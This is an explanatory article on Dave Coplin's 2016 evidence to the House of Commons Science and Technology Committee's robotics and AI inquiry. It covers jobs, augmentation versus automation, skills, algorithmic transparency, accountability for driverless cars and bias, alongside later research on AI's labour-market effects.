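# Dave Coplin's 2016 evidence to the House of Commons inquiry on robotics and artificial intelligence

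## The inquiry, the witness and the hearing

On 28 June 2016 Dave Coplin, Chief Envisioning Officer at Microsoft, answered questions from the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which was then three months into an inquiry on robotics and artificial intelligence (AI). Coplin told the MPs that AI should extend what people can do, and that those who build it must be open about how it works and answer for its results. He also said that government should encourage the technology while providing a "safety net". The committee drew on his answers in a report that it agreed on 13 September 2016 and published on 12 October 2016.

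### How the inquiry came about

A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs that examines a subject and makes recommendations, which the government must answer but need not follow. According to UK Parliament, each departmental committee in the Commons has up to 11 members, who decide their own line of inquiry. They collect written evidence from people and organisations and oral evidence from witnesses in recorded hearings, and they publish both. Governments have undertaken to reply to every report within 60 days, although the Institute for Government points out that they often take longer. In this case, the government published its response on 16 January 2017, 96 days after the report, according to the dates on UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page.

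The inquiry began after the Science and Technology Committee, as part of its "evidence check" work, asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The government could not produce one, so the MPs decided to examine the subject themselves, according to the committee's final report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). They also worried that policymakers tend to look into a new technology too late to have much influence on it, and hoped their inquiry would be "soon enough to be productive and late enough to be relevant". During the inquiry, the government announced a Modern Transport Bill that would deal with driverless cars, and the White House held a series of workshops on the implications of AI.

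Ministers had named robotics and autonomous systems as one of "Eight Great Technologies" in which they expected Britain to lead, and in March 2015 they had agreed to set up a leadership council for the field, according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. By the summer of 2016 the council still did not exist. The MPs had little settled policy to examine, so they spent much of their hearings asking witnesses what a policy should contain. Nicola Blackwood, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, asked one panel whether legislators should try to govern this "technological revolution" or get out of its way.

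The committee opened the inquiry on 22 March 2016 with a call for evidence on four questions. The first was how robotics and AI would affect the UK's workforce and job market, and how the government was preparing for the skills and training people would need. The second was how far the country was exploiting the social and economic opportunities. The third was whether the arrangements for funding, research and innovation would keep the UK at the forefront. The fourth was what social, legal and ethical issues the technologies raised, and how to address them. Coplin said a good deal about jobs and ethics but almost nothing about research funding.

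The committee received 67 written submissions in reply and heard 12 witnesses, six at each of two hearings. The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 24 May records the first six. Rob Buckingham directed RACE, a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Stephen Muggleton spoke for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Nick Jennings for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, and Philip Nelson for Research Councils UK, which represented the public funders of research. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute followed them. On 6 June, between the hearings, three members visited Google DeepMind, a London laboratory, and questioned two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

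### Coplin's job and his book

The Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) for 28 June records that Jim Dowd, a Labour member, asked Coplin about his job title, which Coplin had invented himself. Dowd asked whether there were any junior envisioning officers, and Coplin replied that he was raising a ten-year-old one. More seriously, he said he had grown "fed up" with an industry that talked about technology and ignored the people who use it. He wanted to start from what people should be able to do in the future, then work back to the technology and policy they would need. He added that a job that was essentially about the future of humanity deserved a somewhat pompous title.

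As one would expect from someone in his post, his evidence offers many examples and questions for society at large, but little engineering detail. He said that both he and Microsoft believed AI was probably the most important technology anyone was working on, but elsewhere he rarely made clear whether he was speaking for himself or for the company.

Coplin had set out some of this thinking two years earlier in *The Rise of the Humans* (2014), a 152-page book for general business readers. He argued that people felt as if the machines were taking over and that they could turn this "digital deluge" to their advantage. His main subject was information overload at work. Microsoft's *The Rise of the Humans*, a summary on the company's UK government blog, describes office workers who chase an empty inbox, try to do several things at once, and can need as much as 23 minutes to get back to a task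 after an interruption. Coplin blamed the bad habits of a first generation of connected workers, who used technology to speed up old ways of working instead of rethinking the work itself.

Machine learning was part of Coplin's remedy. He argued that only algorithms could sort data in such volumes, and that tasks that follow rules would therefore pass from people to machines. People would still decide what to ask, because a machine can only answer the questions that someone gives it. He held to that view of machines in front of the committee.

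The book came up late in the session. Chris Green, a Conservative member, read out a line urging readers to "take back control of the potential that technology offers our society", and said it might resonate quite a lot at the moment. Five days earlier, the UK had voted to leave the European Union after a campaign in which the Leave side's slogan was "take back control". In the book, taking control meant things like consumers deciding the terms on which companies could use their data. Green used the line to raise a more political question, asking whether government alone should decide how society handles AI or whether the public should have a part in it.

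### The session of 28 June

Coplin appeared on the second of the day's two panels. The first consisted of Rose Luckin, a specialist in learning technology at University College London; Angus Knowles-Cutler, a senior partner at the consultancy Deloitte; Michael Osborne, who taught machine learning at Oxford; and Paul Mason of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. They took questions 83 to 117, with a break while the MPs voted, and much of the session dealt with the jobs that machines might take over. Coplin sat through it, and his first words to the committee answered the earlier panel as much as the chair. He said he worried about the line of questioning because it set humans against machines.

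Coplin appeared alongside Mike Wilson, General Industry Sales Manager at ABB Robotics, which supplies industrial robots. Their panel ran from question 118 to question 159. Coplin answered 28 of the 42 questions and Wilson 16, including two that both answered. Wilson kept to manufacturing, where people program and control the robots. When Green asked about driverless cars, Wilson said they were outside his expertise. Coplin took most of the questions about software that learns and the ethics of using it.

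Coplin and Wilson were the only two of the 12 witnesses who spoke for companies that make robots or AI. Wilson's subject was the factory floor, so Coplin was in effect the AI industry's only representative at the hearings. DeepMind gave its views in a written submission and during the members' visit, but nobody from the company appeared before the committee in public, so Coplin's was the only large developer's account of itself that the MPs could challenge at a hearing. Dowd challenged it most persistently. Twelve of Coplin's 28 answers concerned Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft had released on Twitter that March and withdrawn within a day, after users got it to post abuse.

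### What "AI" meant in 2016

In March 2016, the month the inquiry opened, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Donnelly (2016), writing to Blackwood for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, thought that AlphaGo's success had helped create the new interest in AI. AlphaGo could only play Go, and the committee took it as typical of the field. For its report, the committee borrowed a definition of AI as a set of statistical tools and algorithms that make up software for a single area or task.

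Much of the recent progress had come from machine learning, in which an algorithm uses large quantities of training data to find a statistical rule linking each input to the correct output, such as an email's text to the label "spam", instead of following rules written by a programmer. Osborne told the committee that recent advances came less from fundamentally better algorithms than from the supply of data. He said translation had long looked too complex to automate, but machine translation began to work once researchers had enough human-translated text. Luckin objected to treating machine learning as the whole of AI, and pointed to other kinds of system that can explain their decisions.

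The witnesses largely agreed that general AI, meaning a machine with something like the full range of human abilities, was far off. Luckin said that researchers were a long way from it, Osborne called it "a very distant prospect", and Jennings had told the May hearing much the same. Cotton-Barratt, the only one to offer dates, said that in surveys the average expert expected an even chance of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of it within the 2020s. He warned that it was extremely hard to have any confidence on the question.

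Coplin went further than any of them. After he described software agents that would one day plan and book a holiday for their users, Dowd suggested to him that all this was processing and not understanding, and Coplin replied, "Absolutely". He said even the term "artificial intelligence" was "bogus at this point", because the machines had no intelligence and were "simply processing against an established pattern".

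The remark conflates two claims. One is that the systems of the day were narrow, which hardly anyone at either hearing would have disputed. The most advanced systems are no longer the single-task programs that the witnesses had in mind. By late 2026, a single general-purpose model can hold a conversation, write large computer programs and prove new mathematical theorems.

Coplin's other claim, that processing patterns does not amount to intelligence, is harder to settle from results, because today's models also learn their abilities from patterns in data. No other witness suggested dropping the term "artificial intelligence". The committee came closest to his view when it wrote that translation programs do not "understand" language as a person does. It did not repeat the word "bogus", and it kept the term in the title of its report.

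### From the hearing to the report

The transcript went online on 5 July 2016, according to the date in UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016). Blackwood stopped chairing the committee on 19 July, and Tania Mathias, another Conservative, took over as interim chair. Mathias had attended the June session but had not asked Coplin any questions. She chaired the meeting on 13 September at which five members agreed all 99 paragraphs of the draft report. Blackwood and Dowd, who had asked 23 of the 28 questions Coplin answered, did not attend. When the report was published on 12 October, Mathias told the press that AI machines had "narrow and specific roles", according to the Science and Technology Committee's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016).

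The committee used Coplin's oral answers in eight paragraphs of the report:

| Paragraph | Subject | Question Coplin was answering |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Machines that support people in their jobs | 118 |
| 31 | Creativity alongside scientific skills | 119 |
| 32 | Role models for young people | 119 |
| 45 | Openness about how algorithms reach a result | 156 |
| 49 | Human bias in algorithms | 124 and 156 |
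| 51 | Privacy | 124 |
| 52 | Accountability | 150 and 156 |
| 66 | Who should take part in setting the rules | 124 |

Eight paragraphs of the report draw on Coplin's evidence, a fair number for one of 12 witnesses, but they use only five of his answers. Four were replies to Blackwood, and the fifth was to Graham Stringer, a Labour member who had asked who should develop regulations. The members included nothing that Coplin said to Dowd, so they left out the "bogus" remark and the whole discussion of Tay. They kept his statements of principle, but someone who read only the report would not learn that an MP had pressed him at length about one of Microsoft's own failures.

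Microsoft also sent the committee a written submission, listed as ROB0046 in the published evidence. The committee did not cite it anywhere in its report. It did cite the submission from Wilson's company, ABB, and it twice quoted another Microsoft employee, the researcher Kate Crawford, from an article in *The New York Times*.

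## People helped by machines or replaced by them: jobs and skills

Blackwood first asked whether AI would eliminate jobs, and then what skills people would need. Coplin based his reply on a distinction between augmentation and automation.

Augmentation means using a machine to extend what a person can do, while automation means having a machine carry out a task that a person did before. The same tool can do both, as Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, looked at how people used it to write blog posts and articles. The median conversation in its chat applications took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, a version built to carry out long tasks on its own, contained only one human instruction.

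A machine can also help one worker by taking over the work of another. Knowles-Cutler of Deloitte told the MPs about a 12-hour day he spent as a graduate analyst in 1985, reading microfiches in a library and doing sums on a hand calculator. A younger colleague had recently repeated the work in 40 minutes. Knowles-Cutler gave this as an example of technology making workers more effective, and pointed out that his industry had grown a great deal since 1985. But six librarians had helped him that day, and he had already told the committee that half of Britain's librarian jobs had gone in the previous 15 years.

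### Coplin's argument

According to the Science and Technology Committee transcript, Coplin said that personal computers had enabled people to "achieve more than they could on their own", and he assumed AI would do the same. He argued that "humans versus machines" was the wrong starting point because it led people to think about saving labour when they should be thinking about creativity. If they began with what people could achieve, the way forward would be "not about massive disruption in the workforce" but about new markets and opportunities. Policy's main task would then be to build a "pipeline of skills" to supply them.

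Coplin gave no figures and did not argue for the assumption on which the rest of his case depends, that AI would affect work as personal computers had. It is unclear whether he was making a forecast or giving advice. His wording ("if you start in that place") suggests advice, but then the outcome depends on whether employers take it. Knowles-Cutler said employers weigh the cost of labour against the cost of technology, so they hold back from automating while workers are cheap and plentiful and speed up when they are not. A better public conversation would not change that calculation.

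### What technology had done to British jobs

The best evidence for Coplin's view of the past came from Knowles-Cutler. Deloitte had worked with Osborne and his Oxford colleague Carl Benedikt Frey to examine 360 types of job using official statistics. They concluded that technology had destroyed about 800,000 UK jobs in 15 years and directly or indirectly created 3.5 million. The new jobs paid £10,000 more on average, and every nation and region of the UK had gained overall.

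A net gain of 2.7 million jobs is good evidence against the fear that computers leave people with nothing to do. It is weaker evidence for Coplin's claim that technology has "never been about humans versus machines". Half the country's secretarial, travel agent and counter clerk jobs had also disappeared, and the totals do not show how many of those workers moved into the new jobs in technology, creative work, business services or care. Knowles-Cutler also did not explain at the hearing how Deloitte decided that technology had "indirectly" created a job.

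*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites work by the economist David Autor and colleagues on inventions that extend what workers can do. Such inventions have historically created new occupations, but in recent decades they have not added demand for labour as fast as automation has removed it.

Stringer asked why national productivity was not rising if technology had made people so much more effective. Knowles-Cutler replied that the productivity gains had come in sectors that had lost many jobs, including 300,000 in retail and 100,000 in manufacturing, while business, professional and financial services had made only "fairly anaemic" gains since the financial crisis.

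Wilson was as hopeful about jobs as Coplin, but he had no objection to the word "automation". British manufacturers used about 31 robots for every 10,000 employees, compared with about 160 in Germany, and he wanted them to catch up. He said the car industry employed thousands of people who would not have had jobs there without robots. Knowles-Cutler had pointed out that far fewer people worked in it than in the 1970s. Both statements can be true, because Wilson was comparing the industry with what it would have become without automation.

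### Whether AI would repeat the pattern

Knowles-Cutler did not assume that his good news would continue, saying that for the next 15 to 20 years "we may be in new territory". The work with Frey and Osborne estimated that about 35% of existing UK jobs could be automated within 10 to 20 years, including perhaps 2 million in retail, 1.5 million in transport and 1 million in accommodation and food services. Jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. He stressed that the 35% described what was technically possible, leaving aside cost, practical difficulty and political resistance. Employment figures therefore cannot directly confirm or refute it.

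Osborne argued that algorithms could now replace cognitive as well as manual work, including that of paralegals, junior lawyers, accountants and auditors. He said this made it much harder to see what work only people could do. If he was right, the personal computer is a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs, because workers displaced by earlier machines could move into jobs that required thought.

Osborne also argued that a machine can eliminate a job without doing all of it. Word-processing software replaced the typing pool even though it could not make coffee or chat with colleagues. Driverless vehicles could likewise replace many drivers even if they never load a passenger's bags. Coplin's argument relied on the human abilities that machines lack, but Osborne's examples show that those abilities may not save a job if the employer doesn't think they are worth paying for.

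Osborne did not think Knowles-Cutler was too optimistic about the number of new jobs, but he worried about what they would pay. A truck driver who lost work to an autonomous vehicle might find service work at a much lower wage, because the social skills that are hardest to automate are also common and so not well paid.

Whether a more productive worker means more jobs or fewer depends largely on demand. In an interview with Singh (2026), *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*, the King's College London economist Bouke Klein Teeselink gives the example of a freelance researcher who sells ten pieces of research a year at $10,000 each. If AI halves the time each piece takes and competition halves the price, the researcher has to sell 20 pieces to earn the same income. Researchers will have more work than before if the lower price more than doubles demand, and less if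 demand grows by less than that. Assembly lines increased employment in the car industry because many more people could afford a car. Klein Teeselink says economists still know little about which occupations would follow that pattern.

Osborne later came closer to Coplin's language. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT was released, he told the Science and Technology Committee that AI was "better thought of as an augmentation of human labour". Greg Clark, then the committee's chair, asked whether that was only a temporary restriction. Osborne agreed that no law kept AI limited, and thought it might match or far exceed human ability within the century, though not immediately. He was describing what AI could do at the time, whereas Coplin had presented augmentation as the nature of technology in general.

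Knowles-Cutler, who gave evidence on the same day, shared some of Coplin's complaint about "humans versus machines". He found the contrast too "binary", since machines take over tasks within jobs, but he concluded that the country should find out what was coming and take it seriously. Anyone planning to retrain workers needs to know which jobs are at risk, so estimates of job losses are useful for the skills policy that Coplin wanted. Osborne added that the industrial revolution had needed new institutions to deal with child labour, and that even a change no bigger than that one would need new institutions too. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) describes a survey in which six in ten people in the UK thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created.

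### Call centres and holidays

Coplin had played down disruption in the workforce, but eleven questions later he described call centres as "one of the great areas of disruption that is about to come". He was telling Dowd what Microsoft had learned from Tay, and said that artificial agents would transform the industry. For him, this raised the question of whether customers needed to know that they were not talking to a human being. He did not mention call centre workers, and Dowd did not ask about them.

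Coplin's other example was booking a holiday. In 2016 a traveller had to search separately for destinations, flights, hotels and things to do. A software agent that knew the traveller's tastes would need only the destination and would negotiate the rest. For the traveller this is augmentation, because it saves hours of unpaid searching, but the software would also be doing much of a travel agent's job. Part of the forecast has come true. According to Anthropic, travel itineraries are now among the most common personal plans that people ask Claude to make.

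In both examples, the person the machine helps is the customer. Coplin did not argue that call-centre staff would move on to harder calls, or that cheaper services would create work elsewhere. His two statements are consistent only if "disruption" in the call-centre industry does not affect its workforce, or if new markets make up for the losses. The second is possible, but it is a claim about job numbers and pay, and he wanted the discussion to move on from those.

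Call centres have since provided some of the best evidence that AI can help workers. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) describes a large field study of customer support by the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. An AI assistant raised productivity on average, and did so much more for novices and lower-skilled staff than for experienced workers, apparently because it passed on the best workers' methods. This is much like the augmentation Coplin described. However, *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) points out that when beginners gain most, a firm may be able to maintain its output with fewer new recruits.

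More than 300,000 administrative and customer-service roles in London remain highly exposed to AI, according to The Independent's *AI puts 46 per cent of London jobs at risk* (2026). "Exposure" here refers to jobs whose content is most likely to change. Despite the headline, it does not forecast how many jobs will disappear.

### STEM, creativity and what children can make

After asking about jobs, Blackwood asked about skills. She said the UK had a crisis in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and problems with basic skills. Coplin agreed that STEM was "really important" but wanted people to stop separating it from everything else, because "without art and creativity, innovation is dead". He was proud that the UK had put computer science in the curriculum. He said the next step was to equip everyone to use technology to improve their own lives, including people who did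 not want to become computer scientists.

Coplin thought that dystopian pictures of robots put children off, and that schools needed role models who combined empathy and creativity with technical ability. He thought this would also help with what he called the "gender issues" in attracting people to science and technology. Near the end of the session he returned to the point with Green, saying that adults should talk to children about what they could make, and that once the children's "lights go on" they would not care whether they were using robots or AI.

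Wilson's experience partly supported Coplin. A Lego robot competition had excited a sizeable number of schools, but the children's interest dropped off because there was no next stage. Coplin said little about what should happen once children were inspired.

Other witnesses also wanted a broader education. Luckin said that schools concentrated on routine cognitive skills, which are the easiest to automate, but that pupils also needed to negotiate, communicate and combine information from several sources. Knowles-Cutler said employers were looking for "purple people", who mixed knowledge of technology (blue) with knowledge of business and people (red). Neither made a case for teaching more art or music. Blackwood, a musician, called Coplin's answer an argument for STEAM, which adds the arts to STEM.

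Coplin's advice depends on creative ability keeping its value as machines improve. Frey and Osborne found that musicians, architects and artists were much more resistant to automation than most workers, which gave him some support. In its written evidence, the innovation charity Nesta explained this resistance by saying that computers do best when someone can specify a problem well and measure success, and do poorly when the final form of the product is open.

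In paragraph 20 of its report, the Science and Technology Committee doubted that this protection would last, and cited Osborne's remark that it was "much less clear what remains as the preserve of human labour alone". Osborne was talking about cognitive work, such as that of lawyers and accountants, and had not mentioned creativity. The committee applied his remark too broadly, but its doubt was reasonable. In January 2023 Osborne told MPs about programs that wrote like people and turned text into pictures. He also recalled that people had laughed in 2013 when he and his colleagues gave fashion models a 98% probability of being automatable. By 2023, firms were selling images of digital models to fashion brands.

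### How the committee used the argument

The committee opened its discussion of work under the heading "Machines versus humans?", which is close to the phrase Coplin had objected to. The paragraphs under that heading are about productivity and include a Barclays estimate that investing £1.24 billion in automation could add £60.5 billion to the value of UK manufacturing over a decade. The committee then set out the disagreement about job losses in eight paragraphs, without mentioning Coplin.

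Coplin appears in paragraph 24, at the start of a passage on "job augmentation". Knowles-Cutler's account of his working day comes next, without the part about librarians. Jennings then says he expected AI to work "in partnership" with people, and Muggleton describes machines that sift millions of hypotheses from genetic data and present the best to scientists. Muggleton compared this to the way a telescope extends what an astronomer can do, and his example of augmentation is more exact than any Coplin gave.

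Coplin had wanted to discuss augmentation instead of job losses. The committee treated augmentation as one possibility among several and left out his prediction about call centres. It did borrow his language in the report's summary, without naming him, when it described AI as "enabling humans to achieve more than they could on their own", which is nearly word for word what he had told Blackwood.

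Paragraphs 31 and 32 give a fair account of Coplin's views on creativity and role models, alongside those of Luckin and the campaign group Future Advocacy. The committee's conclusions, in paragraphs 36 and 37, do not mention the arts or creativity. In paragraph 36 the committee expected better support in existing roles "alongside the potential loss of well-established occupations", and called for flexible education and training that would let people learn new skills throughout their lives. In paragraph 37 it told the government to publish its Digital Strategy, which had been due in January 2016, "without delay".

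The committee did not explain the omission, but most of its evidence focused on technical skills. DeepMind stressed STEM subjects, and the trade body techUK reported shortages in programming, engineering and data science. The MPs had just published a report on the "digital skills crisis". They complained that the government lacked leadership and noted that in July 2016 ministers had announced the closure of the UK Commission for Employment and Skills, which had studied the future of work two years earlier.

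### The evidence since ChatGPT

Coplin's claim is easier to test now that researchers can observe how people use AI. Anthropic classes a conversation with Claude as augmentation when the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback. According to Anthropic (2026), 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai service in November 2025 were augmentation and 45% were automation. Automation dominated among businesses that connected Claude to their software. These figures do not measure the effect on jobs.

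Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, linked the two kinds of use to employment. They used ADP payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% after November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the rest, leaving the exposed group 19% below where it would have been had it kept pace with the others. This gap came mainly from a fall in hiring, and the rate at which people left did not rise. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

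They then used Anthropic's classification to separate occupations in which people mostly use AI to automate tasks from those in which it complements the worker. For the youngest group, each additional standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of automating use was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower. Complementary use showed no such decline, and for workers aged 41 to 49 it was associated with growth 2.4 points higher. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites another study that found a similar split, with demand falling in occupations prone to automation and rising in those prone to augmentation.

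Augmentation is real and is associated with steady or growing employment, but it is only part of what is happening. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the patterns they report. The gap between the most and least exposed occupations roughly halves once they account for education, and some of the difference in trends began before ChatGPT. Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, which *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also cites, found that AI was not the main reason for falling employment among people early in their careers.

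Studies that find no overall job losses could still have missed some. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) asked how large the missed losses could be. US workers reported that AI saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours. Even if employers had turned all of that time into job cuts, the two main employment comparisons that Meng and Chen re-estimated would have been too imprecise to rule out cuts of that size.

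Klein Teeselink compared UK firms and occupations that were more exposed to AI with those that were less exposed, before and after ChatGPT's release. The groups followed similar trends until the release and gradually diverged afterwards. PoliticsHome reports that he used millions of job postings and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025, and that highly exposed firms cut employment by 4.5% on average and junior posts by 5.8%. In his interview with Singh, he said that the study did not decisively show either automation or augmentation, and that firms might simply have stopped recruiting because they did not know whether they would need the staff in a few years.

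Other British evidence is mixed. The Institute for the Future of Work cites an estimate that vacancies in mid-2025 were about 5.5% lower than expected from the earlier link between AI exposure and hiring, but warns that the figure does not allow for other causes, such as changes to National Insurance. *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, from the Greater London Authority, found that tasks were changing within jobs, with limited evidence that staff numbers had changed.

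Osborne told the MPs in 2016 that the more people earned, the safer their jobs were from automation. But in the UK, Klein Teeselink found the decline almost entirely in high-wage industries and occupations. Osborne's warning about cognitive work has proved more accurate than his income figures.

King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) describes research by Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey on hundreds of millions of job postings in 39 countries. They found that wages rise when AI takes over the routine part of a job, such as a human resources specialist's paperwork, because fewer people can do what remains. But wages fall when AI takes over the expert part, as with some junior software engineers, because more people can then do the job. Klein Teeselink recommends training in judgment, creativity and dealing with people, which is close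 to what Coplin told the committee.

The fall in junior hiring creates a problem for that advice. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less recruitment. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that output per person had risen while junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring. Managers there increasingly wanted autonomy and judgment. Klein Teeselink points out that young people have traditionally gained expertise by doing a firm's tedious work for modest pay, and that if AI does this work, "that pipeline dries up". Coplin had talked about filling the pipeline from schools but said nothing about the first jobs in which people learn the rest of their skills.

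## Transparency, accountability, bias and privacy

Coplin discussed the ethics of AI mainly in two answers. When Stringer asked who should develop regulations (question 124), he replied that society needed "intelligent privacy", a way to hold the people who write algorithms to account, and a way to limit the biases they build in. According to the Science and Technology Committee transcript, when Blackwood pressed him on driverless cars near the end of the session (question 156), he listed some "fundamental building blocks" without defining them: algorithms must be transparent, their makers must be accountable, and people need to do "lots of work around bias". He said these would not solve the problem by themselves but would provide the tools.

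### Transparency

Algorithmic transparency means being able to inspect the rules or patterns by which a system reached its result. Coplin asked for this when he said he needed to see "the pattern or rules" behind an outcome. But later in the same answer he used "transparent" to mean letting consumers know who wrote an algorithm. Earlier, when talking to Dowd about call centres, he had asked whether customers need to know that they are talking to a machine.

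A company can disclose that it uses a program, who wrote it, or what rules it follows without disclosing the others. A bank could name the firm that wrote its lending software but keep the rules secret, or publish the rules without telling applicants that a program had applied them. Some disclosures are much easier than others: a call centre can tell callers about the machine in one sentence, yet Coplin called that "an open question". He was firm only about inspecting the rules, though in 2016 nobody fully knew how to do this for the most successful systems.

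Deep learning, the technique behind much of the recent progress, passes data through many layers of simple calculations and adjusts the numbers in them until the results match the training examples. An engineer can print out every number and still not find a rule that a person could follow. Osborne told Mathias that he was "a personal critic of deep learning" because he thought other techniques made it easier to check that a system worked as intended. He said researchers had concentrated on small improvements on well-defined tasks and had left interpretation as "a secondary goal". Luckin replied that some kinds of AI were already "absolutely transparent", and described teaching software that shows pupils and teachers how and why it made its decisions.

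Coplin's demand was therefore realistic for some AI systems in 2016. Taken literally, though, it would have ruled out deep learning, and he did not say whether he would accept that result.

The Science and Technology Committee used AlphaGo to show how hard an algorithm's decisions can be to explain. The program won one game against Lee Sedol partly through a move so unusual that commentators assumed it had malfunctioned. AlphaGo could not explain the move, and people could not fully work out the reason for it. An unexplained move hardly matters in a board game, but the committee expected algorithms to replace human decision-makers in finance and medicine too. Nesta had argued that patients might not simply trust the quality of an algorithm, and might want a clear justification from a human.

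Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory wanted to inspect algorithms for another reason, so that investigators could trace the logic of a decision that had turned out "disastrously wrong". Coplin also spoke of being able to "look back to see where the problems occurred". Investigators can work afterwards from technical records that would mean nothing to a patient, who needs a reason she can weigh before treatment. A system could therefore meet Winfield's requirement without giving the patients Nesta discussed the explanation they need.

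In paragraph 45, the committee quoted Coplin alongside Winfield and Cotton-Barratt as supporters of transparency. Cotton-Barratt had asked for "a push towards developing" it, which makes it a research goal, while Coplin's "must" sounds like a condition of using the technology. The committee did not discuss that difference or Osborne's criticism of deep learning. It pointed to a European data protection law, due in 2018, that it said would let people ask for an explanation of an automated decision about them. After the referendum, it could not tell whether or how the UK would adopt that right.

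Microsoft later conceded Osborne's point. More than two years after Coplin's hearing, the company described deep learning systems as "often opaque, even to the engineers who created them" in its *written evidence (DAD0050)* to another parliamentary inquiry. It wanted to find ways of describing these systems that people could understand, without making them less accurate or "exposing trade secrets". Coplin had not mentioned trade secrets, which give a company a reason to keep its rules hidden even when it can explain them.

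Researchers have since learned to identify some patterns in a network's internal activity that correspond to ideas a person would recognise. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so ten years after the hearing, engineers can meet Coplin's demand only in part.

### Accountability and the driverless car

Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to answer for what a system does. As a hard case, Coplin gave what he called "the classic theoretical example" of a driverless car that cannot avoid crashing into one of two groups of people. He asked Green how the algorithm would decide between them.

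Blackwood thought he had chosen the wrong dilemma. A human driver would face the same choice, she said, but everyone would know who was responsible and nobody would wonder whether the driver had malfunctioned. She did not know whether responsibility for the car should lie with the programmer or with the person in charge of it, who might not have the skill to understand the program.

It was a good objection, because the injured need to know whom to sue whichever group philosophers decide the car should hit. They would need to know this just as much after an ordinary crash caused by a faulty sensor.

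Coplin replied that those who make an algorithm or an AI system should be "held accountable for the outcome". This partly answered the question by making the maker responsible rather than the user, and Coplin himself worked for a company that makes such systems. But "the people making the algorithm" could mean an individual programmer, a software company, or the carmaker that bought the software. He also did not say whether they should pay compensation, face prosecution or lose a licence.

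"Accountable for the outcome" is also a demanding standard. Every outcome in Coplin's example is bad, so a maker accountable for outcomes would have to answer even when the car made the best choice available, while a maker accountable only for carelessness would not. Coplin's words imply the stricter rule, though he may not have intended it.

Richard Moyes had described a similar problem with weapons at the May hearing. He said military personnel might not feel comfortable being held accountable for a system they could not fully understand or predict. Blackwood had much the same worry about the person in charge of a driverless car. Making the manufacturer responsible addresses that worry only if the manufacturer can find out what went wrong.

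In paragraph 52 the committee wrote that the key question was "if something goes wrong, who is responsible?", and cited question 156. This is a fair summary of Blackwood's objection, though neither speaker used those words there. The committee then quoted Coplin's answer and his remark about a government "safety net". The Law Society supplied the dilemma of the car that harms some people to avoid harming others, and listed the manufacturer, the software developers and the owner as parties who might be liable. It also warned against leaving the matter to judges, because the common law develops only after something has gone wrong, at great cost and stress to those involved.

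In July 2016, after the hearings, the government proposed extending compulsory motor insurance to cover motorists who had handed full control to the car. The courts would then decide who was at fault under existing law on defective products and negligence. The committee reported this without saying whether it agreed.

Parliament has since given a more exact answer than Coplin's. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity" with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle can still drive itself safely and legally. In its guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the law firm CMS expects that this entity will usually be the manufacturer or developer. For journeys with nobody on board in charge, ministers can license an operator with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on the way. If someone on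 board is ready to take control, the Act generally protects that person from prosecution for how the car drives itself.

This puts Coplin's principle into a form a regulator could use. The self-driving entity must be competent, in good financial standing and identified in a public register. Ministers may suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation if it commits a traffic infraction. The person in the driving seat need not understand the program, but the car may demand that they take over. If it does, the rules must aim to give them enough time to respond and to ensure that the car remains safe if they do not.

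The Act requires ministers to frame their safety principles so that automated vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". It's safety test contains no rule for choosing between two groups of people. Parliament, like Blackwood, has given more attention to who is responsible for the car than to what the car should do in a rare dilemma.

The main provisions are not yet in force. The official text, up to date to 11 June 2026, still marks the part on self-driving entities and operators as "prospective", and the official copy of the part on criminal liability has the same label. Most of the part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. The government has moved its target for full operation from 2026 to late 2027, according to an online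 encyclopaedia's entry on the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. The earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *Liability to Licensing* (2026).

### Bias and the tea example

Algorithmic bias is a systematic slant in a system's results, which may come from its designers, training data or users. Coplin talked mostly about designers. He told Stringer that every time someone writes an algorithm, it will contain "all the biases that exist in the humans who created it".

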